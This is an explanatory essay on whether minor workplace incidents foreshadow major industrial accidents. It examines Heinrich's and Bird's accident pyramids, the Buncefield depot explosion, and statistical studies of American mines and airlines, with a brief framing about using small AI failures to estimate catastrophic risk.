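# Whether minor incidents foreshadow major industrial accidents, and what this implies for AI failures

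## The question and the terms it needs

Many industrial safety managers believe that small accidents warn of large ones, and that a factory with fewer cuts, sprains and falls is also less likely to have a fire or an explosion. H. W. Heinrich, an American with a background in insurance, gave the belief its best-known form in 1931. It persists in the accident pyramid, a diagram based on the claim that serious accidents, minor accidents and near-misses occur in a regular ratio.

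After the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, the oil industry had to ask whether a plant that has had few injuries for years is less likely to explode than one where workers are hurt every month. It is rarely possible to tell from a plant's own history of explosions. A plant that would have one explosion in a hundred years on average has about a 90 per cent chance of going a decade without one, and a plant ten times safer has about a 99 per cent chance. Ten years without an explosion hardly distinguish the two, so managers, insurers and regulators count more frequent events, such as injuries and small leaks, and try to estimate the risk of an explosion from those.

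People who study AI failures face the same shortage of data. AI systems fail in small ways every day, but the catastrophes these researchers most fear have not happened, so they too ask whether small failures can substitute for the missing data on large ones.

### Hazards, barriers and incidents at one petrol tank

One tank can illustrate most of the terms needed here. Tank 912, at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, could hold six million litres of petrol. *Buncefield*, an account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, describes what happened to the tank in December 2005.

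*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* defines a hazard as the intrinsic property of a dangerous substance, or a physical situation, with the potential to damage health or the environment. The same British law defines risk as the likelihood of a specific effect in a specified period or in specified circumstances. A full tank of petrol is always the same hazard, but the risk changes with the state of the safeguards that keep the petrol from a spark.

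Those things are barriers. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) defines a barrier as any measure, physical or not, planned to prevent an accident or other unwanted event, control it or reduce its effects, and adds that no terminology is accepted across industries. The broad definition is useful because it puts a valve, a written procedure and an attentive supervisor in one category. Tank 912 had several barriers. A gauge measured the rising petrol and set off alarms at three successive heights. A supervisor who heard an alarm could telephone another terminal to have the pipeline shut down. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, was supposed to close the valves automatically. A retaining wall called a bund was there to hold any petrol that escaped.

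At 3.05 a.m. on 11 December the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The reading stayed below the alarm levels, so the supervisor, who relied on the alarms, had no warning. The independent switch also failed. By 5.37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded soon after six o'clock. The bunds then leaked, and fuel and firefighting foam ran off the site.

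A major accident is an event that kills several people or destroys a plant. The Buncefield explosion killed nobody and injured more than 40 people, but it counts because the fire engulfed more than 20 tanks. The legal definition in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* is wider and includes a large emission, fire or explosion that leads to serious danger, even if no harm follows. The narrower definition suits this question better because the dispute is about whether small events foretell actual disasters.

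A minor incident is an event that causes slight injury, slight damage or no harm at all, such as a tanker driver spraining a wrist at the loading bay. A near-miss is a minor incident that did no harm but could have in slightly different circumstances. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and these failures are good candidates for near-misses. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a contractor, but nobody established why it kept sticking.

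Definitions of a near-miss differ. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, cites the international standard ISO 45001, which defines a near-miss as an occurrence that could have caused injury or ill health but did not. It notes that some researchers also count hazardous situations in which nothing has happened yet. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004) puts such situations in a separate category, "undesired circumstance", and gives the example of untrained nurses handling heavy patients. The choice of definition can change a count of near-misses by a large factor, and so change any ratio that includes them.

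In the same workbook, the Health and Safety Executive observes that pure luck often determines whether a bad situation ends as a near-miss or an accident. This makes the belief that minor incidents foreshadow major ones attractive, because if luck is the only difference, anyone who studies the near-miss is also studying the accident, without anyone having died. That is plausible for the sticking gauge but much less so for the sprained wrist, since bad luck can't turn a sprained wrist into a cloud of petrol vapour.

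### Reason's picture of aligned gaps

In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gives the usual picture of how several barriers fail together, comparing a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, and each hole is a weakness that can open, shut or move. A hole in one slice normally does no damage, because the next slice stops whatever comes through. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard reach its victims. Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from the decisions of designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years. The independent switch at Buncefield is a clear example of a latent condition. It needed a padlock to hold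 a test lever in the working position, but the supplier had not explained this. The installers, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, left it off, so the switch did not work on the night the gauge stuck.

The Swiss cheese model took about ten years to develop, with direct help from John Wreathall. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) covers the model's history and its critics. The model is more a picture than a theory, and nobody can use it to work out how many holes a given plant has or how often they line up.

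The number of small failures matters less than whether they coincide. Suppose a plant has three barriers, and each fails on one in a hundred of the occasions when it is needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million such occasions. If the same neglect disables two of them, so that they are always down together, all three fail together once in ten thousand occasions. That is a hundred times as often, although each barrier on its own looks as reliable as before. Something like this happened at Buncefield, where the firm that maintained the gauge had also installed the switch. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the fault in each device made the site depend more on the other.

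A stuck gauge, unlike a sprained wrist, shows that one safeguard on a known path to an explosion has failed. Safety analysts call such an event a precursor.

### Five claims that pass for one

Someone who asserts that minor incidents foreshadow major accidents may mean any of the following.

1. The ratio claim: minor incidents and major accidents occur in a fixed ratio. Heinrich's pyramid, for example, has 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every disabling one.
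2. The prediction claim: places with more minor incidents later have more major accidents.
3. The common-cause claim: minor incidents and major accidents arise from the same causes.
4. The prevention claim: an organization that reduces its minor incidents thereby reduces its major accidents.
5. The reassurance claim: few minor incidents show that the risk of a major accident is low.

The ratio claim and the common-cause claim are easy to confuse. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, identify them as two separate tenets in the literature that grew out of Heinrich's work. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, argues that most attempts to test the common-cause claim did not test it. Researchers checked whether accident counts fit the pyramid's ratio, then drew conclusions about causes from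 the result. But the number of accidents at each level of severity doesn't show why any of them happened.

Another problem is that the top level of Heinrich's pyramid is a disabling injury, which might be only one worker's crushed hand. Even if the ratio of bruises to crushed hands were perfectly constant, it would not show whether either is related to major accidents such as vapour cloud explosions.

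Minor and major accidents can share causes without occurring in a fixed ratio. Wright gives the example of a railway level crossing without barriers. The number of collisions depends on how often cars and trains meet there and how often something goes wrong when they do, such as a driver trying to beat the train or the warning lights failing. The severity of a collision depends on other things, including the train's speed and the number of passengers. If two crossings had the same mix of impatient drivers and broken lights, but one was on a slow branch line and the other on a fast main line, they could have quite different proportions of deaths to minor damage. Wright makes a similar point about trains that run past a red signal. The driver's error may be the same where the track layout rules out a collision as where it doesn't.

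The prediction claim can be true where the common-cause claim is false, because busier sites have more accidents of every kind. If a mine with 100 miners has four strained backs a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a roof fall that kills several people, a mine with 1,000 miners and the same risks per miner has 40 strained backs a year and about a 1 in 100 chance of such a roof fall. Ranking mines by their number of injuries would therefore predict disasters fairly well, even though straining a back doesn't cause a roof fall. But the two mines have the same number of injuries per hour worked, so ranking them by that rate would not predict which is more likely to have a disaster. For this reason Yorio and Moore, who work with records from American mines, run their analysis both with and without an adjustment for hours worked.

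Hours worked are a common cause of strained backs and roof falls in a statistical sense. But safety managers use "common cause" to mean a failing that someone could correct, and hours worked don't qualify because a mine could eliminate them only by closing.

Even among correctable failings, whether minor and major accidents share causes may depend on how far back one looks. The Health and Safety Executive distinguishes the immediate cause of an event (a missing guard on a machine) from the underlying causes (nobody checked the machine before starting it) and the root causes, which are nearly always failures of management or planning. A sprained wrist and an exploding tank will seldom share an immediate cause, but both might well result from management putting off repairs. The common-cause claim can therefore be false of immediate causes and true of root causes at the same plant, and people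 who argue about it without saying which type of cause they mean may not be disagreeing.

The prevention claim is the one that justifies spending money, but a ratio alone cannot support it. Suppose a factory records 29 minor injuries for every serious one, and the manager gives everyone better gloves. Cut fingers become rare and minor injuries fall from 29 to 10, but the gloves do not make the pressure vessels safer. If the serious accidents come from the vessels, next year's ratio will be 10 to one, with as many serious accidents as before. Wright observes that a ratio can merely describe what happened over some period, and that the prevention claim needs a stable one. A sceptic would probably say that even stability over time is not quite enough, because a ratio may hold steady for decades only as long as nobody intervenes to reduce one kind of injury. The manager needs some reason to expect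 that the measure which removes minor injuries also acts on the causes of serious ones, as a better maintenance programme might.

The reassurance claim, that a plant with few injuries has a low risk of a major accident, needs the most evidence. Even if the prediction claim is true, it only lets us rank plants against each other, and the safest plant in a dangerous industry may still be dangerous. A ratio that holds across an industry may also be an average over very different kinds of work. Wright notes that railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident, with little in between. A gang of them could go years without a minor injury, and its manager would learn almost nothing from this about the chance of a death. The injury count also has to be complete, since unreported injuries look the same on paper as injuries that did not happen.

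Above all, the count has to cover the right hazard. The company that ran the Buncefield site evaluated its contractors' performance, but according to the COMAH Competent Authority, the evaluation dealt with personal protection on site and did not assess technical ability. A contractor whose staff wore the right protective equipment could have passed every year while the switch on Tank 912 was missing its padlock.

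## Heinrich's and Bird's accident pyramids

The accident pyramid began with Herbert Heinrich, assistant superintendent of the engineering and inspection division at the Travelers Insurance Company, which insured firms against injuries to their workers. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Nobody has been able to find the research behind these numbers. Only the book's four editions remain, and *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) compares them line by line. Dan Petersen, who helped to write a fifth edition, told Manuele that he too had only those four to work from.

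### What Heinrich counted

In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich explained the reasoning behind the ratio to a group of insurance actuaries in 1929. He distinguished the cause, the accident and the injury, which people often confuse. For example, a worker does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object (the accident) and breaks his arm (the injury). Whether an accident leads to an injury is partly luck, and a ratio such as 300 to 29 to one is an attempt to quantify that chance.

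The book's two famous sets of figures come from different studies. To find the causes of accidents, Heinrich used 12,000 cases from insurers' closed claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts by workers and 10 per cent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and considered the other 2 per cent unpreventable. The first three editions describe the source of the pyramid only as "a most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth, published 28 years after the first, adds that the study covered over 5,000 cases. Manuele doubts that such a late addition is credible.

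It is hard to see how anyone could have counted the 300 no-injury accidents. Insurance files record claims, and nobody claims for a slip that did no harm. Heinrich admitted that there were few data even on minor injuries, "to say nothing of no-injury accidents", but did not explain how he overcame the problem. Manuele calculates that if the 5,000 cases fit the ratio, more than 4,500 of them were records of accidents that hurt nobody. Companies rarely kept such records unless someone had set up a special study, and he thinks the database never existed.

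Heinrich may have worked the other way round, starting from injured workers and asking how often each had had the same mishap before. He would then have needed no files on harmless accidents, and this method would fit his later wording. But this is a guess, and such a count would depend on what people remembered. If Manuele's reading of the 5,000 cases is right, they included only about 15 major injuries. With so few, the true proportion could be anywhere from about one in 200 to one in 600 because of sampling error alone.

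Heinrich changed the wording in the second and third editions. In 1931 he wrote on the chart that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". In 1941 he dropped that sentence and described the accidents as similar and "of the same kind". In 1950 he changed the description to "of the same kind and involving the same person", which he kept in the 1959 edition. He therefore did not limit the ratio to one kind of accident happening to one person until the third edition. He reported no new data and gave no reason for the change.

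This restriction greatly limits what can be inferred from the ratio. Suppose the 330 accidents are all slips by one mill worker on one wet floor. Most are harmless and a few cause injuries, and drying the floor prevents both kinds. The ratio implies nothing about the boiler in the next room. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blog review of the 1941 edition, defends Heinrich on this ground, arguing that anyone who had noticed the word "similar" would hardly claim that preventing slips and trips also prevents refinery explosions.

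If the ratio applies to one kind of accident at a time, as this defence holds, there is no reason for every kind to have the same ratio, and some plainly don't. Manuele imagines a construction worker who backs into an unguarded floor opening on the tenth storey. By Heinrich's figures, he would have ten chances in eleven of escaping without injury. Heinrich also didn't always keep to this narrow version. He wrote that the predominant causes of no-injury accidents are, "in average cases, identical" with those of major injuries, which is a claim about industry in general. But he doesn't seem to have thought of 300-29-1 as a fixed law. According to the blog review, the 1941 edition also contains a ratio of 1 to 82 to 2,553, and a remark that the number of no-injury accidents will probably never be known exactly.

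The injury at the top of the pyramid can also be much less serious than a crushed hand. Heinrich counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner, and as minor if it was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. He added that the great majority of major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments. Manuele infers that almost any injury needing more than first aid would count as major. The original pyramid therefore has no separate layer for deaths.

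### Bird's larger study

Frank Bird, the safety director of Lukens Steel in Pennsylvania, rebuilt the pyramid with far more data. He led a study of 90,000 incidents at Lukens between 1959 and 1965 and found 100 minor injuries and 500 accidents with property damage for every disabling injury, according to a tribute by two of his collaborators (Germain and Clark, 2007). He counted property damage because it was expensive and because an accident that wrecks a machine could often have hurt someone.

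In 1968 Bird moved to the Insurance Company of North America, where he led an analysis of 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies in 21 industrial groups. The companies employed 1.75 million people, who worked more than three billion hours in the period covered. For each serious injury there were 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents with property damage and 600 near-misses. This 1:10:30:600 ratio is usually dated to 1969.

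The size of the study supports the upper three layers more than the lowest, because the 600 came from interviews in which workers talked about near-misses. If all the reported accidents belonged to the upper three layers, they included about 43,000 serious injuries, and the ratio implies some 26 million near-misses, or about 15 for each employee. Nobody counted these near-misses, although the number isn't absurd.

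Bird's two studies also disagree. Lukens had 100 minor injuries for each disabling one, while the larger study found only 10 for each serious one. The difference may be real, since Lukens was a single steel company and the later figure is an average over many kinds of work. It may also come from how each company distinguished serious injuries from minor ones, or from how many small injuries it recorded.

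### Why the ratios differ so much

Several people repeated the exercise. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) collects their results, including Fletcher's study of 50 plants that one multinational ran in 12 countries and Tye's study of reports from 2,000 enterprises. It also adds British Health and Safety Executive figures for four kinds of workplace. The table shows how many lesser events each set of records contains for every event in its top category.

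| Records | Top category | Lesser injuries | Accidents without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | Major injury | 29 | 300 |
| Bird, Lukens Steel, 1959–65 | Disabling injury | 100 | 500 (property damage) |
| Bird, 1969 | Serious injury | 10 | 630 (30 with damage) |
| Fletcher, 1972 | Major injury | 19 | 175 |
| Tye, 1975 | Death | 53 | 480 (80 with damage) |
| British food manufacture | Reportable injury | 5 | 48 |
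| British construction | Reportable injury | 56 | 3,569 |
| British oil production | Reportable injury | 4 | 126 |
| British hospital | Reportable injury | 10 | 195 |

Even among the last four rows, which share a top category, the number of accidents without injury ranges from 48 to 3,569. Some of this variation must reflect the work itself, because a dropped brick misses people more often than it hits them. But a site that logs every dropped brick will also have a much wider pyramid than one that logs only the near-misses that frightened somebody, even if the sites are equally dangerous.

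The ratio isn't stable over time either. In British labour surveys that Rebbitt reports, for every major injury there were 7 injuries with an absence of three days or less in 1990 and 13 in 1995–96. British work may have changed that much in five years, but he suggests the definitions may have varied too.

The labels have changed as people copied the diagram. Rebbitt's table lists the 30 in Bird's pyramid as property damage, but his drawing of the same pyramid labels them near-misses. In SHP, a British safety magazine, one practitioner describes Bird's four layers as deaths, serious injuries, minor accidents and near-misses, which puts deaths at the top and moves each kind of injury down a level. ISHN's *Revisiting Heinrich's 'Accident Triangle'* (2003) describes Heinrich's 300 as unsafe acts, although Heinrich meant accidents that injured nobody, such as falls and flying objects. Someone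 who applies one of these versions to a plant may be comparing quantities that neither Heinrich nor Bird measured.

Heinrich still has defenders. Paul Difford replied to Manuele that no research shows Heinrich to have been wrong, and Rebbitt accepts that Manuele could not completely refute him. That is true, but Heinrich's data are lost, so they can't support his ratio either. Difford himself gives up most of what managers took from the pyramid. According to Rebbitt, he doubts that all accidents share common causes, denies that fewer minor injuries bring proportionally fewer major ones, and thinks that a universal ratio would not apply to any particular industry or company. He keeps the advice to look for common causes when investigating. Busch (2019) makes a better complaint in *Heinrich’s Local Rationality*, that recent critics attribute claims to Heinrich that his writings do not support.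 The misquoted labels suggest that some of his admirers do the same.

### How the pyramid entered management

Managers wanted a way to reduce serious accidents, and Bird offered one. According to Rebbitt's summary, *Practical Loss Control Leadership*, the textbook Bird wrote with Germain, promised that a company could shrink the pyramid and reduce its serious accidents in proportion by reporting, investigating and preventing near-misses and minor incidents. The book first appeared in 1985 and was translated, in whole or in part, into more than a dozen languages.

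Bird also spread the idea through the International Loss Control Institute, which he founded in 1974. Thousands of people attended its courses. While working with the South African Chamber of Mines, he came across a scheme for rating safety in gold mines, and his institute turned it into a general audit, the International Safety Rating System. Germain and Clark, who are not neutral, consider it the basis of more safety management systems than any other document.

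The pyramid made injury targets look like a way to prevent deaths. A factory with 500 workers has too few deaths to track, but it may well have 15 injuries a year that need more than first aid. American companies report these as the recordable injury rate, which is the number per 200,000 hours worked. If deaths and injuries stay in a fixed ratio, cutting injuries by 20 per cent also cuts deaths by 20 per cent, and a company can check every year whether it has met the injury target.

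People who reason this way don't always notice which layer they are counting. Manuele describes a safety director whose company had one death and 30 injuries that required days off work in a year. The director took this as proof of Heinrich's progression, but by Heinrich's definitions all 31 cases belong in the top layer.

Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian foundation that sells safety services, bought Bird's institute in 1991 and later raised doubts about the promise it had inherited. In a 2004 bulletin that Manuele quotes, it wrote that companies that manage small incidents well have fewer of them, but that their rate of major accidents stays the same or even rises slightly. The passage contains no figures, so as evidence it is about equal to a well-placed consultant's experience.

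Behaviour-based safety drew more on Heinrich's claim that unsafe acts cause 88 per cent of accidents than on his ratio. *The Heinrich Model* (Basford, 2017) defines behaviour-based safety as a process for influencing what employees do, ideally before anyone gets hurt. The approach draws on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on how consequences encourage or discourage behaviour. In a typical programme, observers watch people at work, praise safe acts and correct risky ones. Heinrich's percentage and ratio together seem to justify this. If unsafe acts cause nearly all accidents, and small accidents lead to large ones in a regular ratio, then correcting enough unsafe acts should eventually prevent a death.

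Some users added a bottom layer to the pyramid for at-risk behaviours. A ConocoPhillips version from 2003, which Rebbitt reproduces, has one death, 30 injuries with lost workdays, 300 recordable injuries, an estimated 3,000 near-misses and an estimated 300,000 at-risk behaviours. Heinrich had speculated in 1959 that 500 to 1,000 or more unsafe acts or exposures to mechanical hazards come before even one of the 300 narrow escapes. He presented this figure as one that research might establish if it were practicable.

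The 88 per cent figure is even less reliable than the pyramid. Basford notes that supervisors filled in the reports, generally blamed the worker and investigated little further. Manuele has read more than 1,700 incident reports by supervisors and investigation teams, and found the information on causes inadequate in about 80 per cent of them. He also found that insurance claim forms rarely had a place for a cause. Heinrich had made much the same complaint to the actuaries. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and the gears injured him, the insurers' code classed it as an accident with a working machine and attributed it to lathes and gears. Heinrich thought the real cause was disobedience, which the code left out. So he or someone working for him had to decide the cause of each accident from files that were not designed to record it.

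Heinrich also attributed each accident either to a person's unsafe act or to a mechanical condition, never to both, and this rule determined much of his result in advance. A Pennsylvania study of 91,773 cases in 1953, which Manuele cites, counted both. It found a hazardous condition in 92 per cent of the non-fatal injuries and an unsafe act in 93 per cent. Most of those accidents must therefore have involved both, and Heinrich's rule would have left out one cause in each of them.

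Thomas Krause, a leading promoter of behaviour-based safety, came to a similar view. Manuele quotes him as writing in 2005 that dividing causes into behaviour and equipment, a division Krause's own first book had repeated, is not useful and can be harmful. Heinrich does not deserve all the blame for this. His 1941 edition spends nearly 100 pages on guarding machinery and argues that preventive measures on machines work better than those aimed at people.

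### Two hazards in one plant

Even if somebody counted every incident at a plant perfectly, the ratio of incidents to deaths could still mislead the plant's manager. In an invented example, a plant has 1,000 slips a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. It also has five overpressure events a year, in which the pressure inside a vessel rises above its safe limit, each with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a death. The slips contribute 0.1 expected deaths a year (1,000 × 1/10,000) and the overpressure events 0.5 (5 × 1/10), for a total of 0.6, or about three deaths every five years. With 1,005 incidents a year, the plant's pyramid has 1,675 incidents for each expected death.

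A manager who trusts that ratio will expect halving the number of incidents to halve the number of deaths. But the cheapest way to halve the number of incidents is to install better flooring, which prevents slips but does little to prevent major accidents such as explosions.

| | Incidents a year | Expected deaths a year | Change in incidents | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1,005 | 0.60 | | |
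| Half as many slips | 505 | 0.55 | −50% | −8% |
| Half as many overpressure events | 1,002.5 | 0.35 | −0.2% | −42% |

The flooring halves the incident count but cuts expected deaths by only about 8 per cent. Better pressure control would have cut them by about 42 per cent while barely changing the incident count. If the manager pays for the flooring by postponing work on the relief valves, and overpressure events double to ten a year, incidents will still fall from 1,005 to 510, but expected deaths will rise from 0.6 to 1.05.

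American insurance claims followed a pattern similar to the flooring case. Manuele cites figures from the National Council on Compensation Insurance showing that, from 1999 to 2003, claims above $50,000 fell only about a fifth as much as claims below $2,000. The reason isn't clear from the figures, but a company that expected both to fall at the same rate would have been wrong. Later studies test more directly whether minor incidents predict deaths.

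The figure of 1,675 incidents per death correctly describes the plant, and an insurer could use it to forecast next year's deaths as long as the mix of hazards stayed the same. A company can also monitor its own ratios for signs of trouble, as Rebbitt recommends. If near-miss reports stop at one site while injuries continue, near misses are probably still happening but going unreported. But better flooring changes the ratio, as better gloves did in the earlier example, so the manager can't use the ratio to predict how many deaths a safety measure will prevent.

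The exception is a measure that reduces every hazard by the same fraction. If better supervision halved both slips and overpressure events, expected deaths would halve too, and the pyramid would shrink as Bird promised. This is probably the most charitable way to understand him. Germain and Clark credit him with moving attention from individual workers to the management system, which affects everything in a plant. Accident investigators would have to determine whether slips and overpressure events have common causes.

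Heinrich's reasoning holds up well within a single hazard. Halving the number of slips halves the deaths from slips, and the same is true of overpressure events. This favours counting each hazard separately. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* reports a similar proposal by Andrew Hale of Delft University of Technology, in which companies would work out the different accident scenarios and concentrate on the incidents that could lead to a major disaster. Manuele also accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if a high energy source was present, such as a live electrical contact or a moving vehicle. At the invented plant, the manager would count the five overpressure events separately and investigate each one, even in a year when nobody was hurt.

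## Whether minor incidents predict deaths

Places with more minor incidents could still have more major accidents later, even though the pyramid's ratio changes from one set of records to the next. To test this, researchers need counts of minor incidents at many workplaces and a list of the workplaces where somebody later died. The best evidence that minor incidents predict major accidents comes from American mines, while the best-known evidence against it comes from American airlines, chemical plants and construction firms.

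### Deaths in American mines

American mines must report their accidents to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, which gives each mine a permanent identification number. Yorio and Moore used these numbers to follow 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted four kinds of lesser event at each mine in each year, then checked whether anyone died there the next year. They found deaths in 668 mine-years, where a mine-year is one mine operating for one year. Judging by how long each mine was active, the records cover roughly 200,000 mine-years, so about one in 300 had a death.

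The most serious of the four lesser events is a permanently disabling injury, such as the loss of a hand. A lost-days injury keeps a miner off work or on restricted duties. Other reportable injuries need more than first aid but cost no working days. Reportable non-injury events hurt nobody, but they are limited to a fixed list of nontrivial incidents, which includes roof falls, floods, ignitions of gas or dust, failures of hoisting equipment, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery.

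The table compares the years that came just before a year with a death with the years that came before a year without one.

| Average in the previous year | Events per mine, death followed | Events per mine, no death followed | Events per 200,000 hours, death followed | Events per 200,000 hours, no death followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injuries | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
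| Lost-days injuries | 5.48 | 0.53 | 3.62 | 1.70 |
| Other reportable injuries | 2.66 | 0.26 | 1.44 | 0.87 |
| Non-injury events | 1.76 | 0.12 | 1.21 | 0.18 |

Mines where someone was about to die had about ten times as many injuries as other mines, mostly because they were larger. Per hour worked, they had only about twice as many injuries, but nearly seven times as many non-injury events.

Yorio and Moore then estimated how much each additional event raises the odds of a death the next year. The odds are the probability of a death divided by the probability of no death. Because deaths at a mine are rare, the odds are almost the same as the probability. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event multiplies the odds by 1.10. They first tested each kind of event alone, then put all four into one model with the hours worked.

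| Event | Number, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after controlling for hours and the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Lost-days injury | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Non-injury event | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

A disabling injury predicts a death much less strongly once the controls are added. Without them, a mine that has had a disabling injury has 6.63 times the odds of a death the next year, which would raise a chance of one in 300 to about one in 46. With them, the chance would rise only to about one in 220. The main reason is probably that disabling injuries are rare, so a mine that has one is likely to be large. In the model with the controls, a mine with ten times the hours has about six times the odds of a death.

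Even before any statistical controls, using disabling injuries as a warning sign would have missed most of the deaths. Mines averaged only 0.09 disabling injuries in the year before a death, so more than 90 per cent of the mine-years with a death came after a year with no disabling injuries.

The two ordinary kinds of injury, lost-days injuries and other reportable injuries, are no longer associated with deaths in the model that contains both. This does not quite prove that they have no predictive value. Mines with many of one tend to have many of the other (the correlation is 0.66), which makes it hard to estimate the contribution of each separately.

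The association for non-injury events is weak but remains when the controls are included. An odds ratio of 1.02 per event compounds, so a mine with 20 more roof falls than its neighbour would have about 1.5 times the odds of a death. Yorio and Moore seem to have overlooked this compounding when they calculated that about 83 non-injury events have the same effect as one disabling injury. They appear to have divided 6.63 by 0.08, but odds ratios multiply, so about 25 events at 1.08 each would have the same effect.

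Whether to control for hours worked depends on what the prediction is for. An inspector who can visit only 50 mines might reasonably start with those that have the most injuries, because more people are likely to die there, whatever the reason. A manager who wants to know whether a mine is badly run needs to compare deaths per hour worked, and the ordinary injury count adds little to predicting that rate.

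Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the total working days lost to injuries in a year. After controlling for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and mines that lost 16 or fewer were no different from those that lost none. This looks more like Heinrich's pyramid, with a larger effect for more serious harm. But the researchers chose the cut-off points after trying several and looking for noticeable differences in effect, so the pattern may be less clear in new data.

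### What the mines had to report

The counts don't form a pyramid, because the widest layer is in the middle. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) retells the study for mine operators and gives the number of deaths as 772, so for each death there were about two disabling injuries, 129 lost-days injuries, 62 other reportable injuries and 29 non-injury events. These mines had nearly seven injuries for every harmless event, whereas Heinrich's ratio was ten harmless accidents for every injury.

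The reporting rules explain most of this, because a mine must report a strained back that makes a miner miss a shift, but not a stumble that leaves him unhurt.

The same rules probably explain why non-injury events predict deaths better than ordinary injuries do. The legislators and officials who wrote the list had already picked out harmless events that could have been fatal. In Moore and colleagues' breakdown of causes by severity, about 73 per cent of the non-injury events were roof falls and another 14 per cent were hoisting equipment failures. Yorio and Moore remark that the roof and face falls could easily have killed someone (the face is the wall of rock or coal that miners are cutting). By contrast, about a third of the lost-days injuries came from handling materials, which isn't among the ten most common causes of death.

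Some important near-misses went unreported, though. Powered haulage, the vehicles and conveyors that move material around a mine, caused 29 per cent of the deaths but only 0.4 per cent of the reported non-injury events. Haul trucks must narrowly miss people far more often than is recorded. Because the most common cause of death in mines has almost no near-misses on record, nobody can use these data to find out whether such near-misses are a good warning of deaths.

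The association may also arise partly because roof falls distinguish underground mines from gravel pits, which inspectors can already tell apart. Nearly half the mines in the study were sand and gravel operations, which usually have no roof to fall. Underground coal mines have roofs, and also other hazards such as gas, dust and machinery in cramped spaces. The model controls for hours but not for the type of mine. A more informative test would be whether, among underground coal mines, those with more roof falls per hour later had more deaths.

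### The follow-up study

*Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, again controlling for hours but testing each kind of event separately. The results partly reversed. Lost-days injuries now had a significant odds ratio of 1.02 for later deaths and other reportable injuries one of 1.04, while disabling injuries had no significant association. Non-injury events had an odds ratio of 1.03.

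Part of the change must come from the method, since the different types of ordinary injury were no longer included together in one model. Disabling injuries are so rare that a few more or fewer cases could change their result. Yorio and colleagues say that the differences cast doubt on a systematic relationship between these injuries and later deaths. Only non-injury events remained significant in both studies after controlling for hours, but the studies share seven years of data and so aren't independent.

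The follow-up also tested whether deaths predict later incidents. In the year after a death, a mine reported 67 per cent more non-injury events than would otherwise be expected for its hours worked, while none of the three kinds of injury changed significantly. Yorio and colleagues think miners report more after a co-worker dies. If so, a rising count of near-misses may mean people have become more careful. But differences between mines could also produce this result, because a mine with a dangerous roof is likely to have both deaths and roof falls, whichever come first.

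Neither study provides much evidence about major accidents. In the follow-up, 392 of the 413 mine-years with a death had exactly one, so at most 21 could have included an accident that killed several people. One of these was the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 miners. The researchers counted every mine-year with any deaths as a single fatal event so that a few disasters would not dominate the results. This is statistically sensible, but it means they tested whether minor incidents predict the death of a single miner, perhaps in a truck accident, rather than a disaster such as an explosion.

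Moore and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion than their mining data support. They write that reducing near-misses and minor injuries should reduce deaths even if the two have no common cause, perhaps because the effort improves a mine's safety culture. That might be true, but the study compared mines that happened to have more or fewer incidents. It didn't test any effort to reduce them, so it can't show whether preventing minor injuries would also prevent deaths.

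### Airlines with more accidents had fewer deaths

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked a similar question about major American airlines. He compared each airline's rate of non-fatal events between January 1990 and March 1996 with its passenger death risk over the same period. The comparison appears in Barnett (1997), in *Up Where We Belong*, and again, with Alexander Wang as co-author, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000).

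Death risk here means the probability that a passenger who picks one of an airline's flights at random dies on it. Barnett and Wang calculate it by adding up the fraction of passengers killed on each flight and dividing by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, however full the aircraft was, and a crash that kills a fifth of the passengers counts as 0.2.

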